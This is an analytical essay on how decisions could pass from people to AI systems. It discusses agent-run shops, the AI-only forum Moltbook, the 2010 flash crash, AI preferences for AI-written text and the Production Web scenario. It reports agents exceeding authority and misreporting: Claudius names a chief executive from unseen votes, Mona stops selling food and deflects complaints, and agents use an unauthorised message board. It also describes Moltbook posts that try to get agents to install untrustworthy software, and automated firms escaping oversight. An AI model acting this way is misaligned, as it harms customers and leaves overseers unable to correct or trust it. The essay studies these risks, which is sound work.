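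Relative disempowerment could become absolute in this way, especially if energy and raw materials grew as scarce as land. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that the economy might stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive, because other customers would pay more.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe an extreme case of this in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. In their story, robots gain legal rights, join the workforce in 2030 and become the main consumers as well as the main producers. Solar panels then bring in more money than crops, so landowners in one region after another cover their farmland with them, and most of the remaining people starve, though nobody intends to kill them. Critch and Tsimerman wrote the story to answer people who ask how AI could cause extinction, and they offer it as a possibility to avoid, so its dates aren't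 much use as a forecast.

Several things could prevent relative disempowerment from leading to absolute disempowerment. People and their institutions own the land today, so a rise in its price would make many of them richer, though tenants would suffer. Expensive energy gives companies a reason to build power stations. A parliament can also reserve farmland for food, even if a data centre would pay more for it. But these protections depend on the owners remaining human and the parliament keeping its authority, so the process that makes the protections necessary could also weaken them.

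### Shops that agents ran

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, has put them in charge of several small businesses, though nobody has put them in charge of a whole town. In each business, the agent chose what to sell. Co-founder Lukas Petersson says these businesses have no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026), although people still do the physical work.

*Project Vend*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes the first trial. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products. It searched the web for products, set prices, talked to customers, and decided when to restock an item or stop selling it. People from Andon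 Labs filled the fridge and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler.

Claudius lost money. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. Customers had a lot of influence over what it sold. After one jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, Claudius developed a line of metal goods and sold some of them at a loss. Another suggested taking advance orders, and Claudius soon announced a "Custom Concierge" service.

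The results improved later that year. Anthropic's follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared after Claudius got newer models, better records and a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite the second agent.

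People kept the final say over spending in this phase, because Claudius could not pay for anything without asking a human. They also stepped in when things went wrong. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to agree a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts in the United States. Another time, Claudius announced that a member of staff had become the company's chief executive, based on votes that nobody had shown it, and the people running the project had to take the position back.

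By August 2025 the project still had only seven vending machines and a little over $14,000 in total sales, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test an installation in their newsroom. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

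Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026, was a much bigger test. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna, which also runs on Claude models, chose the name, logo, staff and stock of books, candles, games and art prints. The founders helped with the lease and permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), and Andon Labs formally employs the staff.

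After five months, just over $60,000 of the budget was left. The shop had taken in about $20,000 and run up AI costs of about the same amount, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). An article in Entrepreneur puts the loss at $62,000 after four months, but that figure may be the remaining balance. If the takings went back into the budget, the shop had spent about $60,000 in all. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, so rent and AI costs would leave only about $2,500 for everything else, including stock. Presumably Andon Labs pays some of the bills separately, so the real loss may well be larger than the fall in the budget.

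Luna's choice of stock seems to be part of the problem. It priced Richard Rhodes's book *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* at $48, though it usually sells for $25. Slashdot quotes a reporter from the news site SFGate who found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and said its range reminded him of joke Christmas presents. The human clerk wasn't allowed to sell him a soda, so he had to order it from Luna by telephone, and Luna mistook his request for a lollipop order.

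Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. In Andon Market's blog post *On Running a Real Business*, which Luna wrote, the agent claims to make dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. It told Sherwood News that it takes major questions, such as changing the store's opening hours, to a board of people at Andon Labs. But an agent's description of its own freedom is weak evidence, and the SFGate reporter thought people had to approve everything Luna did.

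Andon Labs staff had to correct Luna a lot. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna forgot the attendance policy it had written, and later dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs had prompted Luna to look for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Staff at the lab then reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026). The lab has also stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law.

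Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, with an agent called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May, Mona had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on set-up costs. It arranged the electricity, internet and outdoor seating permits well enough, but on some days it ordered the bread too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the lab's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode.

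These trials show that people can already give an agent broad control over what a small business sells, and that agents have often used that control badly. They are weaker evidence about ordinary businesses, because Andon Labs ran all of them without a similar shop under a human manager for comparison. Andon Labs also cared more about learning what agents do than about retail profits, so it had a reason to tolerate mistakes that would make most owners take over or close the shop. Other businesses may provide more varied evidence, since Andon Labs announced in September 2026 that it was opening its platform for AI-run companies to outsiders, starting with a waiting list.

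### What models are inclined to do

An agent's training may lead it to favour some services over others, even if its owner never mentioned them. Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's business mistakes came from training to be helpful, which made it act like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Luna similarly approved all of its staff's requests for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. Petersson told reporters that more ruthless models had made more money in tests. Two owners with the same profit target could therefore end up with quite different shops if they chose different models.

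Developers describe some of these inclinations in system cards, documents that they publish with a new model to report what it can do and how it behaved in testing. In the office shop, Claudius and its chief executive sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic compares this to a "spiritual bliss attractor state" discussed in its system card for Claude 4.

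None of this establishes that the models wanted a different kind of shop. The overnight conversations show what two copies of a model drifted towards when they talked to each other, and Anthropic mostly stopped them with firmer instructions. Similarly, Anthropic would want its model to decline a dangerous order, so a refusal doesn't show that the model has its own plans for the business. Even a stable preference between tasks in a test might disappear under different instructions.

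But an inclination can affect which services exist even if it isn't a desire. If one shopkeeper won't stock something, customers can try another shop, but if the same model manages both shops, it may well refuse to stock it in either, even if neither owner chose that.

### When the owner wants something else

Many economists would probably object that people are still choosing in all these cases. The grocer bought her agent to make money, and it can make money only by selling things customers will pay for. If it stocks the wrong things, customers will go elsewhere, as they seem to have done at Andon Market. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) places AI in a long history of creative destruction, Joseph Schumpeter's term for the way new firms and products keep replacing old ones. On this view, an agent that stops selling something popular creates an opening for a competitor.

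This reply works well for bread and coffee, because someone with a little money can notice the gap and fill it. It works less well for the north road, where no competitor wants the business. But a human manager might have dropped that route too, since markets have never done much for people who cost more to serve than they pay. So the farmers' loss alone doesn't show that power has passed to the agent.

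A better test is a case where the owner wants one thing and the agent selects another. Suppose the grocer stocks local honey at a loss of $40 a month because the beekeeper is her friend and she thinks a village shop ought to have honey. Her agent has a profit target, so it drops the honey. If she notices and puts it back, and the agent leaves it there, she has prevailed. People also prevailed in Project Vend when they intervened over the onions and the chief executive.

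The agent's decision stands if she doesn't notice it. It may also stand if she does, because overruling it could cost much more than $40. For example, the agent's ordering, pricing and promotions might be so interdependent that changing one means redoing the rest by hand, which she no longer has time for. Competition from other shops could also make her accept the decision. In all of these cases she still chose the profit target, but she didn't decide whether the shop would sell honey.

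The Stockholm café is a real example, if Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, a Vietnamese news report from November 2026, is accurate. During the summer, Mona noticed that the café was throwing away unsold pastries. To eliminate the waste, Mona stopped ordering all pastries and fresh food, and kept only a wrapped chocolate ball that lasts a long time at room temperature. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left, some vowing never to return. Customers could complain to Mona through a telephone on the wall, but Mona just kept telling them the opening hours.

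Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, so its decision to stop ordering the pastries served neither the customers nor the owner's stated goal. The baristas knew about the decision, and Andon Labs could have reversed it in an afternoon but may have held back for the sake of the experiment. The display case was empty in November, months after the orders stopped.

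## Activities with no human participants

When the Stockholm café stopped ordering pastries, customers could see the empty display case. A similar problem in the town's market for van space would be harder to notice, because the delivery firm's manager sees only a monthly total.

A participant is any person or AI system whose choices can change what happens while the activity is under way. The market is AI-only because all its participants are AI systems. The manager owns one of the traders and some of the results affect the farmers, but none of these people takes part. The definition doesn't depend on who set the activity up, since people presumably wrote the software and pay for the electricity in every such case.

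### Five ways of being outside

People can be outside an activity for five reasons, and each one calls for a different remedy.

| Why people are outside | How it could happen in the van market | What would let them in |
|---|---|---|
| A rule bars them | The software accepts bids only from registered agents | A new rule |
| They are too slow | Prices change before a person can read them | A slower market |
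| They can't follow it | The agents trade bundles that no shopkeeper knows how to price | Simpler bundles, or an explanation people can trust |
| Nobody selects them | A man with a van offers his space, but the agents always buy from other agents | A change in how the agents choose |
| They don't know about it | The manager never learns that the monthly total comes from a market | Someone telling her |

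These reasons can overlap. If the council made the market admit people, people would still be too slow to trade in it. By contrast, no rule excludes the man with a van, so he can't ask the council to repeal one, and each agent that passed him over may have had a sensible reason.

An activity isn't AI-only in any worrying sense just because machines exchange messages without people. Much of the economy has relied on such exchanges for decades. When a customer pays by card at a grocer's shop, for example, several computers approve the payment and no person reads the messages, but the computers are only carrying out the customer's decision about what to buy.

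Three questions give a better idea of what people have lost: whether they can enter the activity on terms that give them some chance of affecting it, whether they can understand what is happening and why soon enough to act, and whether they can stop it, which may take much more than finding an off switch. People can't enter the machines-only parking auction, but a council watches it, understands it and can end it, so it is still ordinary automation. People can neither enter the van market nor understand it in time to act, and nobody has tried to stop it.

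The answers also depend on who is asking. The manager could probably withdraw her agent from the market by calling its seller, but a farmer on the north road wouldn't know whom to call.

### A forum that bars people

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is the best-known activity that bars people from taking part. It works like the discussion site Reddit, with topic-based communities, votes and threaded comments, but only AI agents may post, though people may watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers and connect to a language model. An owner tells the agent to read Moltbook's instructions, and the agent then registers. From time to time, it fetches a checklist from the site and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps posting or commenting.

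Within days, agents seemed to be debating whether they were conscious, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

The rule against people was easy to get around. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could access the site's database, which showed that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) points out that the site has each agent solve a puzzle before posting, but a person can solve it by hand or with a language model and then post through the agent's account.

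People can also influence Moltbook without breaking the rule. Owners write the files that give an agent its personality, beliefs and posting habits, which is why 10a Labs considers the agents closer to "directed personas" than to independent actors. An owner might tell an agent what to post this afternoon, or might have written a general instruction weeks ago and forgotten about it. Only the second owner has left the agent to decide what to post, but the posts could look identical in both cases.

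### Telling agents from their owners by the clock

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate human influence from the agents' own activity using the times of their posts. The data covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over the site's first fourteen days. Li reasoned that an agent left alone runs on a schedule and so posts at regular intervals, whereas an owner may prompt it at any hour.

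Li measured how regularly each agent posted with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, and another leaves gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13. Both average four hours, but the coefficient is about 0.18 for the first agent and 1.3 for the second. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided.

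The method requires at least five posts, and only 9,838 agents had made that many. Li classed 15.3% of them as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. Li also looked for the first post in each of six viral episodes, none of which started with a clearly autonomous agent. The talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism and the promotion of cryptocurrencies all started with irregular accounts. The account that posted the first manifesto against humanity fell in the undecided range. But such posts became about one-seventh as common after the site closed for a few days and reopened, which Li took as a sign that people had been keeping them going. The phrase "my human" came from the site's suggestions to agents, and the evidence on a supposed secret language was mixed.

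That last result is weaker than it sounds, because Li could classify the first poster by timing in only four of the six episodes. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, four agents drawn at random would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time (0.847⁴). A language model can also easily produce a post like the first one about consciousness, which linked error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, although Li argues that the post's sophistication suggests careful human writing.

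Li's main check on the method used the site's closure after the security breach. When the site reopened, every owner had to log their agent in again. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the agents posting were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, so Li concluded that agents with active human operators had come back first. Elsewhere, Li writes that the agents on schedules resumed before the human operators did. Li also gives the length of the closure as 44 hours, but the closing and reopening times in the methods section are about 68 hours apart. Even without these inconsistencies, the check would be hard to interpret. A fully automatic agent also needed its owner to log it in, so an early return shows that the owner was paying attention, but not who decided what the agent posted.

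### What irregular timing shows

An agent that wakes at regular intervals can still post at irregular ones. Suppose an agent wakes every half-hour without human intervention and posts with probability *p* each time. The number of wakings from one post to the next has an average of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so the coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*). If the agent posts one time in ten, its coefficient will be about 0.95, close to Li's threshold for human influence. Li would class it as autonomous only if it posted more than three times in four. If it also posted more when the feed was busy, its coefficient could easily exceed 1 without any human involvement.

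Lewis (2026) makes this objection in *Autoreflection*, without the arithmetic, and adds other possible causes of irregular posting. Another agent may mention the agent and trigger it early, the site may limit how often it can connect, or its owner may shut the laptop. The second agent in the example above could have a thirteen-hour gap just because someone turns off its computer at night. Lewis accepts that very regular posting around the clock points to a machine, but treats irregular posting as only weak evidence of a person.

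*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran its own agents on Moltbook and encountered some of these problems. The researchers scheduled each agent to wake every twenty minutes for a week. When a session hit a technical limit, they restarted it by hand, occasionally at a different frequency. Li's method might have detected these restarts as intervention, even though the researchers weren't telling the agent what to write.

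Li also assumed that agents check the site no more than once every four hours. An agent that posted once per visit could then post six times a day, but the agents Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes instructions to check every thirty minutes. It also reports that the site changed its instructions six times in forty days, so the two studies may have relied on different versions.

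Zerhoudi and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from irregular timing. Of the hundred most active agents still running at the end of the forty days, 99 were irregular. The busiest had acted 58,995 times, with a median gap of 12 milliseconds between actions. People can't type that fast, so the researchers read the pattern as a sign of automation, with programs working in bursts and then falling silent. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because Li used only the times of posts, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues combined posts with comments and looked at exceptionally active agents. But an irregular schedule can't identify a human author by itself.

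Li acknowledges having no posts known to be human or autonomous on which to test the method, and that timing was unrelated to promotional language or other signs of human involvement in the text. In an author's note, Li adds that the work took less than three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may contain errors. The figures of 15.3% and 54.8% are probably best read as the shares of regular and irregular posters.

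Better evidence that people were involved, which doesn't depend on timing, comes from the database and from a live trial in which researchers ran OpenClaw agents themselves. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that most actions that looked autonomous still had some human oversight behind them, such as someone noticing a failure, restarting a job or telling the agent to check its email. The agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act alone.

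Some accounts were almost certainly automatic. Lewis studied one called eudaemon_0, which posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, including two posted less than a thousandth of a second apart, each more than 700 characters long. It wrote mostly about how agents can decide whom to trust, a subject close to its job of building a security tool for its owner. So a person's project may have determined what the account wrote about, even if a machine wrote every word.

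### What the agents did there

Moltbook had a great deal of posting but little conversation. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) found that 93.5% of comments in the first three and a half days received no reply and 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of those who started a thread never commented in it.

In aggregate, however, the site resembled a human forum. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that a few posts drew most of the comments and that interest in a post faded at about the same rate as on Twitter. Votes rose more slowly than comments as a discussion grew, whereas on Reddit they rise together. Even so, someone who saw only the overall statistics might not realise that the participants were machines.

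The people who ran the site had a lot of control over its agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared old versions of the instruction files with changes in the agents' behaviour. A limit on posting took effect immediately, but agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became a step in the checklist. The people who wrote the checklist could change the habits of thousands of agents at once, including agents whose owners had never read it.

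A few operators could also dominate the discussion. Li found that four accounts, probably under one person's control, wrote 32% of all comments in the early data, nearly all of them on 5 February. 10a Labs saw spam campaigns reach about 5,000 posts in a minute, which is too fast for anyone to follow the forum, even though people can read any single post.

Moltbook kept running after the publicity faded. In March, Meta said it was buying the site and hiring its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, according to the Associated Press' *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026). By 6 October, De Marzo and colleagues had counted about 185,000 agents that had ever posted or commented. The number of weekly active agents had peaked near 124,000 during the launch and since fallen to less than a tenth of that, but agents were still adding about 10,000 posts a day.

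On 1 October, the Brazilian magazine Exame sampled the site's posts. Its article *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) reported that ten accounts produced 52% of the sampled posts from June to September, up from 6% for the ten busiest accounts in the viral phase. The share of posts mentioning Crustafarianism fell from 16.7% to 0.7%, while the share mentioning agent engineering rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. Exame concluded that there was plenty of automation but no proof that the agents decided by themselves what to publish.

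Moltbook is AI-only mainly because of its rules. A person can post through an agent, most of the text is in ordinary language, and the site's owners can take it offline, as they did in its first week. Still, it shows how quickly people will set up agents to talk to one another, even when there is no obvious profit.

### Too slow to take part

On 6 May 2010, the American futures market crashed faster than people could respond, although no rule kept them out of it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The trading programs were simpler than today's AI agents, so the case provides evidence about speed but little about modern AI.

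At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program that tried to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about twenty minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size, which the company had carried out partly by hand, took more than five hours.

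High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They avoid holding many contracts for long, so they soon began selling too. Their programs passed the same contracts back and forth, which raised trading volume, and the mutual fund's program sold faster as volume rose. The E-mini's price fell about 3% in four minutes.

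Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 E-mini contracts, nearly 2,000 a second. They accounted for about 49% of E-mini trading in those fourteen seconds, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. The SEC and CFTC compared the trading to a game of hot potato. A human trader could have placed an order during that time, but could not have based it on current conditions, because the market would have changed before she finished reading the screen.

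At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. The trouble continued in individual shares, some of which traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all made at prices at least 60% away from those of minutes earlier.

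The exchange's safeguard paused the market automatically. People had chosen in advance what kind of price movement should trigger it. Setting such rules in advance is a real form of control, and probably the only one available in an activity this fast, but it works only for problems that somebody has foreseen.

In those fourteen seconds, people were too slow to take part or to follow what was happening. Understanding the crash took much longer than stopping the fall in futures. The SEC and CFTC published their report almost five months later. In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his home in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, though people still disagree about how much he contributed.

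It makes sense to say that people weren't participating, even though they owned the programs and had written their rules. A trader who sends a program to the market is in some sense trading, just as someone who posts a letter is communicating, but the writer of a letter knows what it says. The traders' rules settled how each program would respond to the others, and none of the traders had chosen, or could have predicted, what the programs would do together.

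### When AI systems choose other AI systems' work

People can also lose their place in an activity that is open, slow and easy to understand if the AI systems in it keep choosing others. In *AI–AI bias* (*PNAS*, 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested for one such tendency. They collected human-written descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, and had language models write competing versions. They then asked models to choose between items based on one human-written and one model-written description, and swapped the order to account for models favoring whichever came first. A small group of people made the same kinds of choices for comparison.

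| Item described | AI systems choosing the AI-written version | People choosing the AI-written version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

These figures are for text by OpenAI's GPT-4. The result for products is the most striking, because people leaned towards the human version while the models leaned heavily towards GPT-4's. For papers and films, people also preferred GPT-4's text, so the models may have favoured it partly because it was better written.

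Repeated selection would make these differences matter more. If a paper with a human-written abstract had to win three independent comparisons in a row against papers with AI-written abstracts, it would succeed about 6% of the time (0.39³) with people choosing and about 1% of the time (0.22³) with the models choosing.

The study is limited because its models are now old, newer ones may behave differently, and few people took part in the comparison. Sellers can also respond by having a model write their advertisements, in which case they would stay in the market but no longer describe their own services. Laurito and colleagues expect this response, and worry that sellers would in effect have to pay for AI writing tools to compete.

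### Markets made of agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), mostly from Google DeepMind, ask how separate a market of AI agents would be from the human economy. They call a market permeable if what happens in it readily affects the human economy, and vice versa. They call it intentional if people design it for a purpose, and emergent if it grows out of many separate decisions to use agents. They think current trends point to a large market that is emergent and highly permeable.

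The van market is emergent, because nobody planned it, and permeable, because parcels in the town arrive late if its prices jump. A game in which agents compete for points worth no money would be much less permeable. Separation makes an AI-only activity safer to experiment with, because a crash inside it doesn't spread. But a completely separate market would be of little use to anyone, so its owners will usually have a reason to connect it to real money and goods.

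A forum conversation that no person is reading can still do damage outside the forum. 10a Labs classed 1.48% of the Moltbook posts it examined as malicious, including attempts to obtain passwords or get agents to install untrustworthy software. An agent that reads such a post may be running on its owner's computer with access to the owner's files.

Tomašev and colleagues prefer that people design agent markets deliberately. They suggest, for example, giving each person's agent an equal budget of virtual currency to bid for scarce resources, so that owners of better agents don't start with more to spend. Equal budgets would help with fairness among owners but wouldn't let anyone follow the bidding.

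*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market of agents that Microsoft researchers built to see how it would behave. Some agents acted for customers who wanted a meal or work done on their homes, and others acted for businesses. The customers, businesses and payments were all simulated. A customer's agent searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. A typical experiment had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

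The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool gave them the right businesses to consider. They did worse when they had to search more realistically, and having more options didn't reliably help. Some models were so easy to manipulate that dishonest sellers received all the payments, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the attempts.

Most models also strongly tended to accept the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than offering better quality did. All the sellers in the experiment were AI systems, so it didn't test what would happen to a human seller, but the result suggests that a plumber who finishes a job before answering her messages would lose to an agent that replies within a second, even if her price was lower. Her delay would matter only because of how the customers' agents choose, since a leaking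 pipe doesn't require a reply that fast. A customer could presumably fix this by telling their agent to wait an hour and compare offers.

It is harder to tell how much agents already buy from one another with real money. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 addresses for the cryptocurrency Ethereum in Moltbook posts and comments, and confirmed that 3,529 of them had past transactions. But as with posts, it is unclear from an address whether an agent or its owner was responsible, and many people had come to Moltbook to promote cryptocurrencies.

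### Activities that people don't know about

In all of these cases, somebody knew about the activity. People could also have no part in an activity because they don't know it exists. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents in a test had used an unauthorised message board.

The manager of the delivery firm may be in this position even if no agent hid anything from her. She might have the authority to close the van market and the ability to understand it, but never ask about it because the monthly total looks normal. A rule that excludes people is easy to find by reading the rules, and a market too fast for people leaves records that someone can study later. But nobody studies those records without a reason to look for them, so a list of known AI-only activities will probably be too short.

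## How decisions could pass to AI systems step by step

Any owner in the town could refuse to buy an agent, or cancel one she had already bought. An argument that decisions will pass to AI systems anyway has to explain why people who are free to refuse mostly won't. Writers on gradual disempowerment put the argument in different ways, but it generally needs five premises:

1. AI systems come to decide better than people, or more cheaply, in most roles.
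2. People and organisations that delegate to AI outcompete those that don't.
3. Human review becomes the slowest step in the work, so organisations thin it out.
4. Institutions have served people largely because they needed people.
5. No outside body stops the process, because states and culture face the same pressures.

Premises 1 to 3 describe how people lose real authority inside a firm or an office. Someone could accept these premises and still expect a good outcome, as most residents of the town probably would. So the argument also needs reasons to think that people would end up worse off (premise 4) and that nobody would fix this (premise 5).

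### The Production Web

Andrew Critch's Production Web, from the 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, is the most detailed story of how this could happen. It begins with software that reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can also direct their staff for them and settle disputes. Companies in nearly every industry adopt it, and some replace their chief executives with it. Companies that don't adopt it begin to lose business.

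The most automated companies then deal increasingly with one another, because they negotiate faster than anyone else. They cover materials, property, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing that can build almost anything, so together they no longer need outside supplies. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

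Next, the people who are supposed to oversee these companies lose track of them. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks run by people are too slow, and regulators lose the records they need for audits. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Nobody can win a competition case either, because that depends on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are getting cheap goods.

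Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival. By then, people depend on the factories for their basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out, and people die.

Critch tells the story four times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow quickly, so stricter countries relax their rules or become irrelevant. In a much faster version, automated organisations give homeowners free cars and yachts to discourage them from asking for regulation.

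Critch means the repetition to show that the order of events hardly matters, and compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and who walks in front matters little. In the story, competitive pressure similarly keeps the process going, so making one company's AI safer or shutting that company down wouldn't change the ending.

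The different versions make it plausible that the ending doesn't depend on whether AI replaces managers or engineers first. But they all assume that companies with fewer people in charge keep beating their competitors, so they aren't evidence for that assumption. Critch also gives little explanation of how the story gets from cheap goods to vanishing oxygen. The companies do well by selling to people for most of the story, so Scott Alexander's doubt about closed loops applies here too. Critch also acknowledges that competition sometimes raises safety standards.

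### Cheaper decisions

An AI system can replace a person even if it makes worse decisions, provided it costs enough less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each order a human buyer places earns a shop $10 before her pay, which comes to $6 an order. An AI agent chooses worse, so its orders earn only $7 each, but they cost ten cents each to place. The owner makes $4 an order with the human buyer and $6.90 with the agent.

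Rare large losses could reverse this. If one in a thousand of the agent's orders also caused a $5,000 loss, the agent would cost another $5 an order on average, and the human buyer would be the better choice. The agents in Andon Labs' shops may not have met even the lower standard, since the shops lost money.

Kulveit and colleagues give further reasons to expect firms to delegate to AI. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also follow rules on minimum wages, safety and payroll taxes that have few equivalents for AI. Once firms expect to automate a job, they have less reason to train people for it, which makes automation more necessary later.

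The larger the advantage of delegating firms, the faster they would displace the others. If they start with a tenth of a market, they will need about 111 years to reach half of it by growing 2% a year faster than the rest, or about 23 years by growing 10% a year faster. Imitation could be much quicker, because a manager who sees a rival doing well can buy the same software the following week. But managers also copy practices that don't benefit their firms, so rapid adoption wouldn't prove that delegation gave anyone an advantage.

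*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code.

The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. A more cautious estimate, which compares developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so He and colleagues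 are more confident about the direction of the effect than about its size.

This is a large gain, but it doesn't show that delegation helps a company beat its competitors. The study didn't measure what the extra code was worth, and spending on the company's main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. The claim that firms which delegate will drive out the rest still relies mostly on reasoning about incentives.

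### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

Many economists would object that the tasks AI can't do will limit the gains from automating the ones it can. Suppose restocking a shop takes 100 minutes, with 90 spent choosing goods and doing paperwork and 10 spent unloading the van. Software that did the first part instantly would make restocking ten times faster, but improving the software further couldn't speed it up any more. The people who unload would then be the scarce resource, so their wages should rise. If the scarce task were a judgment, such as whether to trust a new supplier, the person who made it would gain influence as well as pay.

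Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection, inspired by the simulations of Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise while machines make the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse before automation is complete. On this view, rising wages wouldn't show that people were safe. But the projection assumes that the share of tasks only people can do falls to zero within a fixed time, and the economists object that some tasks may never be automated.

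People who are hard to replace don't necessarily have any authority. The person who unloads a van may be impossible to replace and still have no say in what it carries. Bottlenecks like this therefore protect people's income better than their control over decisions, unless the bottleneck is decision-making itself.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that organisations learn to use the results of AI research much more slowly than the research advances, and they expect this learning to take decades. Factory owners, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing part of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it.

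The software company's results partly support their view. Announcing the target barely changed output. Developers produced about 12% more when they started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came with months of further use. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Many banks and town halls presumably resemble the older repositories more than the newer ones.

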